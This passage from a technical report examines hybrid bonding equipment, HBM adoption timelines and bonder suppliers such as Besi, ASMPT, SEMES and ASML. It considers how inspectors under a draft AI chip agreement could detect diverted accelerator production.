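| 3D NAND flash | W2W | No | Kioxia, YMTC and others |

### What owning a bonder implies

A W2W bonder is weak evidence of AI chip production because most plants that own one have an obvious commercial reason to. The evidence will get weaker if Zhang and colleagues are right that makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, will adopt W2W next. But a W2W bonder in a plant that packages processors deserves more attention than one in a sensor factory, because TSMC has used W2W bonders for the final step in attaching AMD's stacked cache.

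A D2W bonder is stronger evidence of AI chip production because it has fewer uses and fewer owners. Zhang and colleagues describe the D2W business as currently concentrated at TSMC and Intel. The owner of an undeclared site with a group of D2W bonders would find it hard to explain them as equipment for camera or flash production, but could still claim to be making server processors, and that might be true.

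Declared plants are a different problem, because a line that bonds server processors could also bond accelerators. Suppose that TSMC's SoIC capacity is 15,000 wafers a month, counted in wafers of base dies, and that someone diverts 1% of it. AMD has not disclosed the size of the MI455X's base dies, but even at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest possible, 150 wafers would hold about 9,750 of them. At two per accelerator, that is enough for nearly 4,900 accelerators a month before losses, far above the draft agreement's threshold of sixteen H100s. A list of bonders would not reveal the diversion, so inspectors would need production records or some other way to check what the machines had bonded.

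HBM deliveries offer one such check. The diverted accelerators would need almost 60,000 stacks a month, whereas Monaka and AMD's desktop processors use no HBM. A D2W line is much more likely to be making AI chips if the packaging plant it supplies receives large deliveries of HBM.

The absence of a D2W bonder is poor evidence that a site isn't packaging AI chips. A plant without one could still assemble an accelerator designed like Nvidia's Rubin, though not AMD's MI455X, and most of the leading AI chips sold in 2026 are Nvidia's.

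## When will high-bandwidth memory switch to hybrid bonding?

Memory makers will probably not use hybrid bonding for large volumes of HBM before 2029. Samsung and SK hynix kept microbumps for HBM4, the generation that AMD's MI455X uses, although the press reported as recently as 2025 that Samsung would start using hybrid bonding in HBM4 in 2026. SK hynix does not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for the next generation, HBM4E, either. HBM5, due around the end of the decade, is therefore the first likely candidate.

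The switch has been delayed partly because JEDEC, the association that writes standards for memory chips, allowed taller HBM stacks, which removed much of the pressure to switch. This is the usual explanation, but cost, yield and customer demand must also have contributed, because Samsung still planned to use hybrid bonding for HBM4 after JEDEC had raised the height limit.

### How the date slipped

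SK hynix once planned to mass-produce 16-high HBM4 with hybrid bonding in 2026, but it was also studying MR-MUF for the same product, and TrendForce reported that yields were not yet high. By mid-2025 Samsung looked likely to switch first. TrendForce's *HBM Hybrid Bonder Demand Reportedly Rising in 2H25* (2025) cited a Korean newspaper report that Samsung would introduce hybrid bonding with HBM4 as early as 2026 and SK hynix with HBM4E. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were all still making prototypes at the time.

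A year later, TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) described 16-high HBM4E as the earliest likely use. Two weeks after that, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026) put Samsung's large-scale production in 2029 or 2030. Over twelve months, the expected wait for Samsung had grown from about one year to three or four, so today's forecasts are more likely to be too early than too late.

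JEDEC raised the height limit from 720 microns, which applied up to HBM3E, to 775 microns for HBM4, but press accounts disagree about when. Tom's Hardware dates the change to January 2026. *なぜ巨大チップは歪んで壊れるのか* (大原, 2026), an article on HBM4 packaging, still gave the limit as 720 microns in August 2026.

JEDEC (2024) said in July 2024 that the HBM4 standard was nearly complete, and published it in April 2025, with stacks of up to sixteen dies. The announcement does not mention height, but TrendForce's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Standard, Potentially Easing Pressure on Hybrid Bonding Adoption* (2025) reported within days that the nominal thickness was 775 microns for both 12-high and 16-high stacks. JEDEC's members had apparently agreed on that thickness a year earlier, since TechPowerUp's *JEDEC Agrees to Relax HBM4 Package Thickness* (2024) relayed a Korean report of it in March 2024.

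The higher limit made it possible for Samsung to keep microbumps, but the correct date implies that something else persuaded it to do so. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026), Samsung publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4 in May 2025. That was a month after JEDEC published the standard and more than a year after the first reports of the new height. Samsung helped write the standard, so it must have known about the extra 55 microns when it made the commitment.

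### How much room each layer has

A simple calculation shows what the height limit means for a stack. If the limit is *H*, the base die has thickness *b* and the stack has *n* memory dies, then each layer has room

*r* = (*H* − *b*) / *n*

This room has to hold one memory die and the gap beneath it. Hybrid bonding leaves practically no gap, so the die can fill the whole layer. Microbumps need a gap. The table below is based on the assumptions that this gap is 10 microns, the base die is 55 microns thick, and the memory dies are equally thick.

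| Height limit (microns) | Memory dies | Room per layer, or die thickness with hybrid bonding (microns) | Die thickness with microbumps (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 12 | 55 | 45 |
| 720 | 16 | 42 | 32 |
| 775 | 12 | 60 | 50 |
| 775 | 16 | 45 | 35 |
| 775 | 20 | 36 | 26 |
| 825 | 20 | 38.5 | 28.5 |
| 900 | 20 | 42 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 47 | 37 |

The assumed thickness of the base die has little effect on these results. If it were 20 microns thicker, each layer of a 16-high stack would lose just over 1 micron.

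Published die thicknesses mostly match the table. TrendForce and an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* both say the memory dies in HBM are typically 30–50 microns thick. Tom's Hardware reports that SK hynix thins the dies in its 16-high HBM4 to "around 50 microns". That figure would suit a 12-high stack, but it cannot be right for a 16-high stack under 775 microns, because sixteen such dies would measure 800 microns before adding the base die or any gaps. The same article later mentions "sub-50-micron dies", and the real figure for 16-high is probably closer to 35 or 40 microns.

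Microbumps are already difficult to use in 16-high stacks. TrendForce explains that grinding a die too thin reduces its performance and makes it more fragile, so SK hynix has been keeping its dies thicker and narrowing the gaps between them. Moulding compound flows less easily through narrower gaps and can leave voids. Jaesik Lee, who heads package engineering at SK hynix's American subsidiary, said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that the gap in 16-high HBM4 is half that in 12-high. According to Tom's Hardware, he called filling that gap while controlling warpage the main manufacturing challenge.

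A 20-high stack would be even harder to fit within the present height limit. Its dies would have to be about 26 microns thick with microbumps, which is below the published range, or 36 microns with hybrid bonding. This is the strongest height-related argument for switching.

The height argument for hybrid bonding mostly disappears if the limit rises. At 1,000 microns, a 20-high stack with microbumps could use dies 37 microns thick, about the same as hybrid bonding would allow at 775. Even 900 microns might be enough. That would give each layer of a 20-high stack 42 microns, the same as in a 16-high stack under the old limit of 720, which SK hynix has already built. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a 16-high HBM3E part that SK hynix fit into the height of the 12-high version by roughly halving the die thickness, the gap between dies and the bump spacing.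 The part shows that microbumps can work in about 42 microns per layer, but not that a plant could make millions of them cheaply.

### Whether 775 microns is a physical ceiling

Lee argued at Hot Chips that HBM cannot grow much taller than 775 microns because a standard logic wafer is that thick. The memory stacks and the processor sit side by side under one cold plate, a metal block that carries heat away. Before attaching the plate, the packaging plant grinds the tops of both to expose bare silicon. A taller memory stack would stand above the processor.

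This constrains designs with a single layer of logic, but JEDEC's members have been discussing raising the height limit. In March 2026, ZDNet Korea's *차세대 HBM '두께 완화' 본격화…삼성·SK 본딩 기술 향방은* reported that they were considering 825 to 900 microns or more for 20-high stacks. TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) reported that the new limit would start with HBM4E. By July, TrendForce was reporting a range of about 900 to 1,000 microns for generations including 20-high HBM5.

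The limit for HBM5 was probably still undecided. 莊's *HBM封裝技術轉向*, a Taiwanese article from the same month, treats an increase from 775 to 1,000 microns as already decided, but it draws on the same Korean outlet as TrendForce, which describes the increase as under discussion. Tom's Hardware also still wrote of discussions in late August.

Changes to the processor are part of the case for a higher limit. ZDNet Korea says that stacking logic dies with SoIC can make the processor tens of microns thicker than 775, which could allow the memory beside it to be taller too. Hybrid bonding in the processor could then help memory makers avoid using it in the memory. Nvidia and Amazon reportedly plan to use SoIC, and Nvidia's Feynman is due to have stacked dies in 2028.

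However, stacked logic does not require taller memory. AMD already places hybrid-bonded processors beside HBM of standard height, so designers can keep the two level by thinning the logic dies or by other means. Taller stacks are also slower and less efficient, because signals must travel further between the memory dies and the base die. Lee's ceiling is better understood as a limit that suits today's packages and that the industry can raise if enough companies want to.

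An industry source told ZDNet Korea that memory makers favour a higher limit on stack height because they cannot replace all their existing equipment and hybrid bonding would require heavy investment. The source added that some in the industry think as little as 50 extra microns would be enough for 20-high stacks with microbumps. This looks optimistic given the calculation above. At 825 microns, the dies would be 28.5 microns thick with a 10-micron gap, so manufacturers would need either narrower gaps or thinner dies than the published range.

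ZDNet Korea's sources say JEDEC has to settle important standards 12 to 18 months before a product goes on sale. If HBM5 first ships with Feynman in the second half of 2028, JEDEC should decide on HBM5's height in 2027. That decision will be better evidence of the need for hybrid bonding than any current forecast.

### What the memory makers plan

SK hynix has the most influence on the date because it sells the most HBM. TrendForce projected that it would ship 59% of all HBM in 2025, with Samsung and Micron at about 20% each. Lee said at Hot Chips that he did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, which makes HBM5 the earliest possible generation to use it. SK hynix has an interest in this view, because its MR-MUF process works well and its competitors would like to make that process obsolete. But SK hynix decides what its own plants will use, so Lee's statement is better evidence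 than an outsider's prediction.

The company is nevertheless preparing for a switch. In March 2026, according to industry sources cited by Tom's Hardware, it placed its first order for mass-production hybrid bonding equipment, a single system that combines machines from Applied Materials and Besi and costs about $15 million. Counterpoint Research interpreted the purchase as a shift toward production-scale use. That seems premature, because one system is closer to a pilot line than a factory. If the system is a Kinex, it can hold at most six bonders.

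SK hynix has also verified a 12-high stack made with hybrid bonding, according to Zafar's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack*, which draws on Korean press coverage. The company said yield had improved but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the process is nearly ready or still ruins most stacks.

Samsung has a larger plan and is setting up a line with about 50 D2W hybrid bonders at its Pyeongtaek campus, according to TrendForce's summary of a report in the Korean trade publication The Elec. Deliveries and installation should begin toward the end of 2026. At the time of the report, Samsung had not completed its main order because it was still negotiating with Besi over the price and changes to the machine.

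Samsung could complete the line without switching its HBM to hybrid bonding, because the line is for both memory and logic. Samsung's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, is promoting a new hybrid bonding process for AI processors. The Elec reports that Samsung internally expects large-scale production around 2030, while another Korean outlet gives 2029. Samsung has promoted hybrid bonding more actively than its rivals and would have reason to advertise an early date, so an internal date this late is fairly credible, though it comes from unnamed sources.

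Micron has said less than the others, and a search found no public date from it for adopting hybrid bonding in HBM. Besi already supplies it with hybrid bonders, according to The Elec, and in 2025 Micron was making prototypes, as the others were. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron is building a $7 billion HBM packaging plant in Singapore, with output expected around 2027, and that SK hynix plans to start production at a $3.87 billion plant in Indiana in 2028. Tom's Hardware suggests that both companies sized these plants for the volumes that hybrid bonding will eventually bring. But a packaging plant can also hold TC bonders, so a new plant is weak evidence of when a company will switch.

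### How the forecasts compare

Bonder makers, which stand to gain from adoption, tended to expect it sooner. In July 2025, Besi predicted that orders for its hybrid bonding systems would rise in the second half of the year, as customers prepared logic and HBM4 products for 2026 and 2027. Besi's customers' plans for HBM4 have since changed.

Zhang and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in October 2026, are the most sceptical. They say the market had expected HBM to become a large user of D2W hybrid bonding from 2028, but they predict this will not happen before 2029, "if at all". SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, who pay for views that differ from the market's, but it has no obvious stake in either type of bonder.

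| Source of forecast | Date | Forecast for HBM | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi | July 2025 | Orders for HBM4 products planned for 2026–2027 | Sells hybrid bonders |
| Industry sources cited by TrendForce | July 2026 | 16-high HBM4E at the earliest, possibly later | Unknown |
| Samsung, according to press reports | July 2026 | Large-scale production in 2029 or around 2030 | Trails SK hynix in HBM sales and wants an advantage |
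| SK hynix | August 2026 | HBM5 at the earliest | Sells HBM made with MR-MUF |
| Zhang and colleagues | October 2026 | D2W not before 2029, if at all | Sell research to investors |
| Micron | No forecast found | Has bonders from Besi | Would have to buy new equipment |

The forecasts from 2026 disagree less than they seem to, because some describe the first product and others describe large-scale production, which could be two years apart. TrendForce expects hybrid-bonded HBM to begin with Feynman, which should enter mass production in the second half of 2028. If Samsung reaches large-scale production only in 2029 or 2030, the first Feynman processors will have to use mostly microbump memory, with at best a small supply of hybrid-bonded stacks.

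Zhang and colleagues' forecast also covers only D2W bonding, so it does not rule out a memory maker replacing HBM's microbumps with W2W bonding and accepting the lower yield.

Memory makers could also switch only partly. An engineer at Brewer Science, a supplier of packaging materials, told Semiconductor Engineering that companies are exploring stacks that hybrid-bond memory dies in face-to-face pairs and join the pairs with microbumps. A 16-high stack would have eight hybrid bonds inside the pairs and eight microbump layers, counting the one above the base die. If each microbump gap is 10 microns, removing eight of them would save 80 microns, or 5 microns per die. A plant building these stacks would need both hybrid bonders and TC bonders, and it would be hard to say in which year HBM switched.

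### What could delay it further

According to TrendForce's summary of a ZDNet Korea report, a memory executive said that discussions with buyers about 16-high HBM are still limited and that 12-high should remain the mainstream choice for HBM4E. A 12-high stack under 775 microns has 60 microns for each layer, so height is no reason to abandon microbumps. TrendForce's article adds that Nvidia may be able to get the bandwidth it needs by putting more 12-high stacks beside each processor.

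Taller stacks could revive demand for hybrid bonding, but the 16-high HBM4 that SK hynix had in qualification with customers in August also uses microbumps. 大原 describes SK hynix tests in which a 12-high stack made with MR-MUF showed no voids under ultrasound and almost no change in electrical resistance after heat and humidity stress. Few customers would pay extra for hybrid bonding while MR-MUF passes such tests.

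Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that process control and cost could now delay the HBM5 date as well. Dishing occurs when polishing removes too much copper, which can keep facing pads from meeting.

*Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) explains that a thinner die bends more easily to match the surface below it, but also warps more and is easier to distort in handling. It lists small voids, especially at die edges, among the main barriers to high-volume production. Hybrid bonding allows thicker dies than microbumps do at the same stack height, which should reduce warping, but its tolerances are so much tighter that this may not be enough.

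Hybrid bonding also makes testing harder. Pax Wang of UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, told Semiconductor Engineering that yield would be "the biggest problem". A plant using microbumps can test each memory layer before soldering, but testing a layer before hybrid bonding can spoil its polished surface. Some manufacturers that now send finished chips elsewhere for testing would also have to buy test equipment, because they could no longer wait until the stack was complete to test it.

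All this makes the first hybrid-bonded stacks more expensive than microbump stacks of the same capacity. Semiconductor Engineering points out that microbump products would set the market price, so a company that switched alone would struggle to compete. The HBM shortage also discourages switching, because when buyers want every stack a plant can make, a drop in yield during the changeover would lose the memory maker sales.

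### New ways to cool the stack

Better cooling used to be one of the main attractions of hybrid bonding. In a microbump stack, the filling between dies conducts heat poorly, and heat from the lower dies has to cross many layers of it to reach the cold plate. Hybrid bonding removes the filling. Samsung claimed in March 2026 that this cuts thermal resistance, the temperature rise for each watt of heat, by more than 20% compared with TC bonding.

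Samsung and SK hynix have both developed another way to remove heat that works with microbumps. Much of the heat comes from the interface on the base die that exchanges data with the processor. Above this interface, SK hynix's iHBM places a block that conducts heat well but not electricity, which gives the heat a separate route out of the stack. SK hynix aims to reduce thermal resistance by more than 30%, according to ServeTheHome. Samsung's version, the Heat Path Block, can lower the peak temperature by more than 35% if it covers over half of the interface, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals a three-phase HBM roadmap* (2026).

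These percentages do not show that the blocks cool better than hybrid bonding, because the companies measured different things. The blocks also draw heat mainly from one hot area, whereas hybrid bonding helps at every joint in the stack. A memory maker could use both. Still, the blocks weaken the case for adopting hybrid bonding, a difficult process, mainly to keep the memory cool.

Lee said that SK hynix cannot add its blocks to any HBM generation already in design, and both companies are testing theirs for HBM5. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC konkretisiert die Fertigung der Base Dies* (2026) reports that TSMC's plans for HBM5 also include a dummy die for cooling. The blocks would arrive in the same generation as the first hybrid-bonded HBM, and could make it easier for memory makers to wait another generation before switching.

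Hybrid bonding may still have an advantage in the tallest stacks because it lets heat escape more easily. SK hynix's slides describe heat as the main limit once a stack reaches about 20 dies, and show hybrid bonding with lower thermal resistance than the company's most advanced form of MR-MUF. Thinner dies make the problem worse because more of the stack is then oxide, which conducts heat poorly compared with silicon.

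The size of the thermal benefit is uncertain. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) notes that very small copper pads may conduct heat less well than simple models predict, and that the boundaries between materials also resist heat flow. Hybrid bonds should still conduct heat better than solder and filling, but the advantage could shrink as the pads get smaller.

### What would make hybrid bonding necessary

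The growing number of connections is the most persuasive reason to expect a switch, because making the stack taller does not add connections. HBM4 doubled the data connections to the processor from 1,024 to 2,048. Semiconductor Engineering expects another doubling, to 4,096, with HBM5, while the Taiwanese article places it a generation later, with HBM5E.

More bandwidth also requires more connections inside the stack. Samsung said at Hot Chips that it is hard to send signals faster through the copper-filled shafts between the dies, so each generation has added more shafts. The shafts take up area and have to sit closer together.

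Doubling the number of connections in a given area reduces the pitch by about 30%. For example, doubling the connections in a stack with bumps 25 microns apart would require a pitch of about 18 microns. According to SK hynix's slides, MR-MUF reaches its limit at about that pitch, and hybrid bonding can go below it.

Semiconductor Engineering puts the limit lower, saying that current microbump methods work down to about 10 microns and that HBM4 has already reached this pitch. An 18-micron limit and a 10-micron pitch cannot both be right for SK hynix's own HBM4, which uses MR-MUF, so the 10-micron figure may describe another method or another part of the package. If microbumps can reach 10 microns in production, they could support roughly three times as many connections per area as at 18 microns, enough for at least one more doubling.

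Memory makers can also make the dies larger. Between HBM2E and HBM4, SK hynix's stack grew from 10 by 11 millimetres to about 12.4 by 11. TrendForce reports that manufacturers are choosing larger dies over hybrid bonding and that this has raised demand for a wide TC bonder from Hanmi, a South Korean equipment maker. But larger dies take up more space beside the processor, and each wafer yields fewer of them.

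Lower power consumption is another reason for customers to want hybrid bonding. An executive at the packaging company ASE told Semiconductor Engineering that hybrid bonding uses about a tenth as much energy per bit as current microbumps. This presumably refers to the energy used to move data across the joint, which is only part of what a memory stack consumes. ASE sells advanced packaging, so it would benefit from wider interest in it.

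Custom base dies are a weaker reason to expect a switch to hybrid bonding than some reports suggest. Samsung already makes the HBM4 base die on an advanced logic process and joins the stack with microbumps, so a more capable base die does not by itself require a new bonding method. The Elec, however, expects hybrid bonding to be particularly important for custom HBM. Samsung plans to let customers move functions from the processor into the base die under the memory. It wants to first replace the standard interface, which takes up more than 32 square millimetres, with one of about 13, and then move the memory controller, which takes up 5–10% of a processor, into the base die.

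Samsung's long-term proposal, zHBM, would require hybrid bonding. It would put the memory directly on top of the processor instead of beside it, so connections could spread across the whole face of the processor and data would no longer have to travel sideways through an interposer. Samsung projects that this would cut the power used to move data by about 70% compared with HBM5. In another projection, zHBM provides about 2.3 times the bandwidth of a system with four HBM4E stacks while using about 100 watts less for memory.

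Such a stack would sit on the hottest part of the package, so Samsung is aiming for only about four memory dies. With dies of equal capacity, that stack would hold a quarter as much as a 16-high stack. Designers would have to accept less memory per stack or add more elsewhere, so zHBM may suit only some accelerators at first.

With four dies, the height limit hardly matters. Samsung needs hybrid bonding for zHBM because microbumps cannot provide enough connections between the memory and the processor, and that would remain true if JEDEC allowed taller stacks. The design also needs wafer-to-wafer (W2W) bonding, so hybrid bonding could enter AI memory through W2W machines even if Zhang and colleagues are right about D2W. Samsung has given no launch date for zHBM.

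## Who makes hybrid bonders, and how tight is the supply?

Die-to-wafer (D2W) and wafer-to-wafer (W2W) hybrid bonders form two separate markets. Besi, a Dutch company whose bonders go into Applied Materials' Kinex, dominates the D2W market. No single company dominates the W2W market, where several suppliers sell mainly to makers of image sensors and flash memory.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Besi is the only company with D2W hybrid bonders in volume production, and other manufacturers are still trying to get their first machine qualified. A chipmaker qualifies a machine by testing it on its own products before using it in production. A company can therefore sell a few hybrid bonders for testing before it is an alternative to Besi.

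### Besi's order count

By the end of 2025, Besi had taken orders for more than 150 hybrid bonding systems from 18 customers (Besi, *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q4-25 and Full Year 2025 Results*, 2026). The headline of its October 2026 results puts the total above 215 (Besi, *Press Releases*, 2026). *What Does Besi Do?* (Sean, 2026) reports from the same results that the number of customers had reached 23.

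These totals count orders, while some older figures count machines that customers already had. Bits&Chips (2023) reported how many machines were "in the field", and Besi (2024) gave a running total of orders since 2021.

| Date | Systems | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Over 20 | Machines in the field |
| End of 2023 | Over 40 (expected) | Machines in the field |
| September 2024 | Over 100 | Orders since 2021 |
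| End of 2025 | Over 150 | Cumulative orders |
| October 2026 | Over 215 | Cumulative orders |

The pace of ordering has more than doubled. Besi took orders for about 50 systems in the fifteen months to the end of 2025, or 3.3 a month, and about 65 in the next nine months, or 7.2 a month. Each total is a rounded minimum, so these rates are approximate. They roughly match Besi's statement that its hybrid bonding orders in the first nine months of 2026 were more than double those for all of 2025.

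The number of machines customers have received is harder to establish. Besi warns investors that customers can postpone or cancel orders, generally without charge. CNA reports that some customers who ordered in the third quarter asked for delivery to fit their production plans for the first half of 2027. Across all its products, Besi took €905 million of orders in the first nine months of 2026 but recorded €718 million of revenue, so its backlog grew.

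If Besi has delivered nearly all the hybrid bonders ordered through the end of 2025, and some of those ordered since, its installed base is probably between 150 and 200 machines. This estimate ignores cancellations and retired machines.

### Who has the machines

Published counts of Besi's customers differ. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the number had risen to 21 from 15 at the end of 2025, but Besi's February release gave 18 for the end of 2025. The figure of 15 also appears in Stock Alarm's (2026) transcript of Besi's July call with investors, so it was not a reporter's mistake. Besi may have been counting in two different ways. *Besi sees orders double on hybrid-bonding demand* (van Gerven, 2026) reported 20 customers in April, which fits better with Besi's written figure of 18.

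A few customers own a large share of the machines. By the end of 2025, one unnamed logic manufacturer had six integrated production lines containing 30 Besi bonders, a fifth of all the systems ordered by then. Zhang and colleagues say logic makes up most of Besi's hybrid bonding business, mainly at TSMC and Intel. Inspectors could probably account for most D2W bonders by visiting a few plants, but the rest would be spread across some twenty other companies.

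Some of those companies don't run chip plants. In the second quarter of 2026, Besi took hybrid bonding orders from two existing customers and one new one, a "hyperscaler", which is a company that operates very large cloud data centres. Hyperscalers design AI chips but usually pay other companies to make them. The buyer may want the machine for research or plan to install it at a contractor's plant. A register of bonders would therefore have to record where each machine is as well as who bought it.

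Besi's published customer list would not help much in building such a register, because it covers buyers of all Besi's products. The list, in Besi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), names 18 customers, which happens to match the number that had adopted hybrid bonding. But it includes Nvidia and several packaging companies without saying what they bought, and it omits Micron, which already has Besi hybrid bonders, according to The Elec. Inspectors would need Besi's delivery and service records.

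### What a bonder costs and how long buyers wait

A hybrid bonder reportedly costs about KRW 6 billion, or roughly $4 million. At that price, the 65 or so systems ordered in the first nine months of 2026 would be worth about $260 million, around a quarter of Besi's total orders in that period. That share seems plausible, since Besi also sells many other kinds of assembly equipment. The $15 million system that SK hynix ordered in March 2026 costs as much as three or four bonders, but the price also covers Applied Materials' equipment, so the system probably contains fewer bonders than that.

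Samsung plans to install fifty bonders at Pyeongtaek. That many would cost about $200 million, which a government willing to build a secret chip plant could afford. It would be harder to buy the machines without the supplier or its government finding out where they went.

A market with one supplier can still have enough machines, and Besi's October results suggest that it can build bonders fast enough despite its growing backlog. Besi expected fourth-quarter revenue to be about the same as in the third quarter, partly because some customers wanted their machines in 2027. Customers facing a shortage would be more likely to ask for earlier delivery. Besi also arranged additional production capacity during 2025.

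D2W bonders are therefore scarce mainly in the sense that few exist and one company makes them. An agreement could rely on Besi being fairly small and having records of almost every relevant sale, but not on a shortage to keep a determined buyer waiting. At the end of 2025, Besi had fewer than 2,000 staff and eight development and production sites in Asia and Europe. Besi cites TechInsights estimates that all assembly equipment, of which hybrid bonders are a small part, made up about 4% of the $136 billion market for chip-making equipment in 2025.

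### ASMPT and the Korean challengers

ASMPT, a Singapore-based maker of assembly equipment, is one of Besi's established competitors. It has shipped some hybrid bonders, but according to Zhang and colleagues, no customer yet uses one in volume production. ASMPT already sells thermocompression (TC) bonders to chipmakers, so it does not have to persuade them to deal with a new supplier.

In May 2026, Applied Materials agreed to buy ASMPT's NEXX business, which makes equipment for depositing metal in advanced packages (Applied Materials, 2026). The sale does not include ASMPT's bonders, so the number of potential hybrid bonder suppliers would stay the same, although Applied Materials would own both a former ASMPT business and a share of Besi.

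Three South Korean companies are also developing D2W hybrid bonders, mainly for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, can test its machines in Samsung's plants. Hanwha Semitech, which supplies TC bonders to SK hynix, has built hybrid bonders for customers to try. Hanmi, a leading supplier of TC bonders for HBM, announced in 2025 that it would invest about KRW 100 billion in a factory for hybrid bonders, but this is little evidence that its machine works well enough for a memory maker to buy.

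Zhang and colleagues say these Korean challengers are catching up with Besi, but the memory makers' purchases suggest that the challengers were still behind in 2026. SK hynix chose equipment from Applied Materials and Besi for its first mass-production order, although Hanmi and Hanwha both sell it TC bonders. Samsung was negotiating with Besi over the machines for Pyeongtaek, even though it owns SEMES. Both companies would presumably have preferred a local supplier if one had offered a comparable machine at a lower price.

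However, the large orders for HBM production are still to come. SK hynix ordered a single system, and Sean reports that a leading memory customer's orders in the third quarter of 2026 were for developing current and future HBM. Memory makers will want at least two suppliers before they equip whole factories, because a second supplier helps them negotiate lower prices and protects them if one falls behind on deliveries. They have several years to qualify a second supplier.

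Accuracy may be less of an obstacle in memory than in logic. Besi's current machines place dies to within about 100 nanometres, and in 2025 the company completed a prototype that aims for 50. The connections in HBM are further apart than those in the most advanced stacked processors, which leaves room for wider pads that can tolerate a larger error. A Korean machine that isn't accurate enough for TSMC's finest pitch might therefore be accurate enough for HBM. It would still have to keep particles off the dies and run fast enough to be affordable, and no public results show whether the Korean machines can do either.

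If SEMES succeeds, inspectors will find it harder to track some bonders. A bonder that SEMES builds in South Korea and delivers to a Samsung plant there would not cross a border or appear in an independent supplier's order book. Inspectors would depend on declarations from Samsung and SEMES, its subsidiary, which they could check by visiting both companies.

### Is ASML building a bonder?

ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, may become the best-resourced challenger. Zhang and colleagues found that it filed 27 families of bonding patents between December 2022 and November 2024, most of them about D2W. A patent family is a group of filings that cover the same invention in different countries. ASML has probably filed more, since later filings were not yet public. The Elec reported in March 2026 that ASML had begun designing the architecture of a hybrid bonder with two Dutch engineering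 companies, Prodrive Technologies and VDL ETG.

ASML has a commercial reason to sell a hybrid bonder. A lithography machine that prints on a bonded wafer has to find the exact position of every die. In one of ASML's filings, the bonder records where it placed each die and passes these positions to the lithography machine, which then needs to check only a few marks. Customers could process bonded wafers faster, and ASML could sell them both machines. ASML also has long relationships with TSMC and Intel, Besi's main customers in logic.

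Besi's chief executive, Richard Blickman, denies that ASML is a competitor. According to CNA, he said the two companies are working together to make Besi's bonders more precise and that, as far as he knew, ASML was interested in "3D transistor stacking inside the chip over the next decade". Besi's share price had fallen after SemiAnalysis published its article, so Blickman had an incentive to play down the threat. ASML has not confirmed that it is developing a bonder.

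The patents don't fit Blickman's account very well. The track-based bonder in ASML's main filing handles individual dies and has stations for inspection, cleaning and plasma activation. Stacking transistors inside a chip would more naturally involve whole wafers. ASML also listed both D2W and W2W bonding in its 2024 plan for flash, DRAM and logic. But large companies patent many machines they never sell, so the filings are better evidence of serious research than of a coming product.

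Even if ASML has decided to enter the market, it is probably years from volume production. Zhang and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to bring the die into contact with the wafer and how to keep the whole track clean. Applied Materials and Besi began working together in 2020 and launched Kinex in 2025. If ASML also took five years from the start of design work in March 2026, it would have a product in 2031. Its experience with alignment could shorten that, but a qualified machine before 2029 would be quick.

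ASML would be the easiest new supplier for an AI agreement to monitor. Any agreement that tracks EUV machines would already require access to ASML's sales and service records, and the same arrangement could cover its bonders.

### Applied Materials' stake in Besi

Applied Materials has become Besi's largest shareholder. In April 2025 it announced that it had bought 9% of the company and had no plans to buy more shares or seek a board seat (Applied Materials, 2025). In October 2026 it announced an agreement to raise its stake to about 20% (CNA, *Applied Materials to raise BESI stake to about 20%*). The purchase is subject to US antitrust review.

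Applied Materials again says it does not plan to increase its stake in Besi or seek a board seat. Its last such statement held for eighteen months, so this one is weak evidence about who will own Besi in 2029.

The two companies were already becoming more closely tied. On 1 October, Applied Materials and Besi extended their partnership beyond die-to-wafer hybrid bonding to new hybrid bonding platforms, thermocompression bonding and the placement of dies on large panels (Applied Materials, 2026). Under the agreement, Besi's engineers will work alongside Applied Materials' teams at Applied Materials' research centre.

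A 20% stake without a board seat would not let Applied Materials decide who can buy Besi's bonders, and Besi would remain a Dutch company under Dutch export rules. The practical effect is on competitors, because a rival to Kinex has to offer both a good bonder and the cleaning, plasma and measurement equipment around it, or find a partner that can supply what it lacks. Hanmi and Hanwha would find it harder to compete if chipmakers started to prefer complete systems. ASML's design already includes these steps.

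Because of the partnership, two companies in different countries can have records of the same machine. Applied Materials would know where it installed a Kinex and how many bonders it contains, and Besi would know how many bonders it supplied. Inspectors could compare the two companies' records, but this check would not cover bonders that Besi sells separately.

### The W2W suppliers

W2W hybrid bonders have at least three established suppliers outside China. EV Group of Austria makes the GEMINI FB, Tokyo Electron of Japan sells W2W bonders alongside a much larger range of other chip-making equipment, and SUSS of Germany makes both W2W and D2W machines. The XBC300 Gen2 D2W makes SUSS another possible competitor to Besi, but if Zhang and colleagues are right, that machine is not yet in volume production.

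A search found no reliable market shares for W2W hybrid bonders, and no running total of machines like the one for Besi. EV Group is privately owned, so it does not have to report its orders every quarter. Tokyo Electron is listed, but bonders are too small a part of its business for its total sales to reveal much about bonder sales.

A rough calculation suggests that W2W bonders are much more common than D2W ones. At about 20 minutes per bond, the 2024 figure from Patel and colleagues, a machine running 80% of the time would bond about 1,700 pairs of wafers in a 30-day month. A flash plant that bonded 100,000 pairs a month would need about 58 of these machines, more than Samsung plans to use on its whole line at Pyeongtaek. Newer machines may be faster, so plants may need fewer of them, but a handful of large flash and sensor plants could still own as many W2W bonders as Besi has sold D2W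 bonders worldwide.

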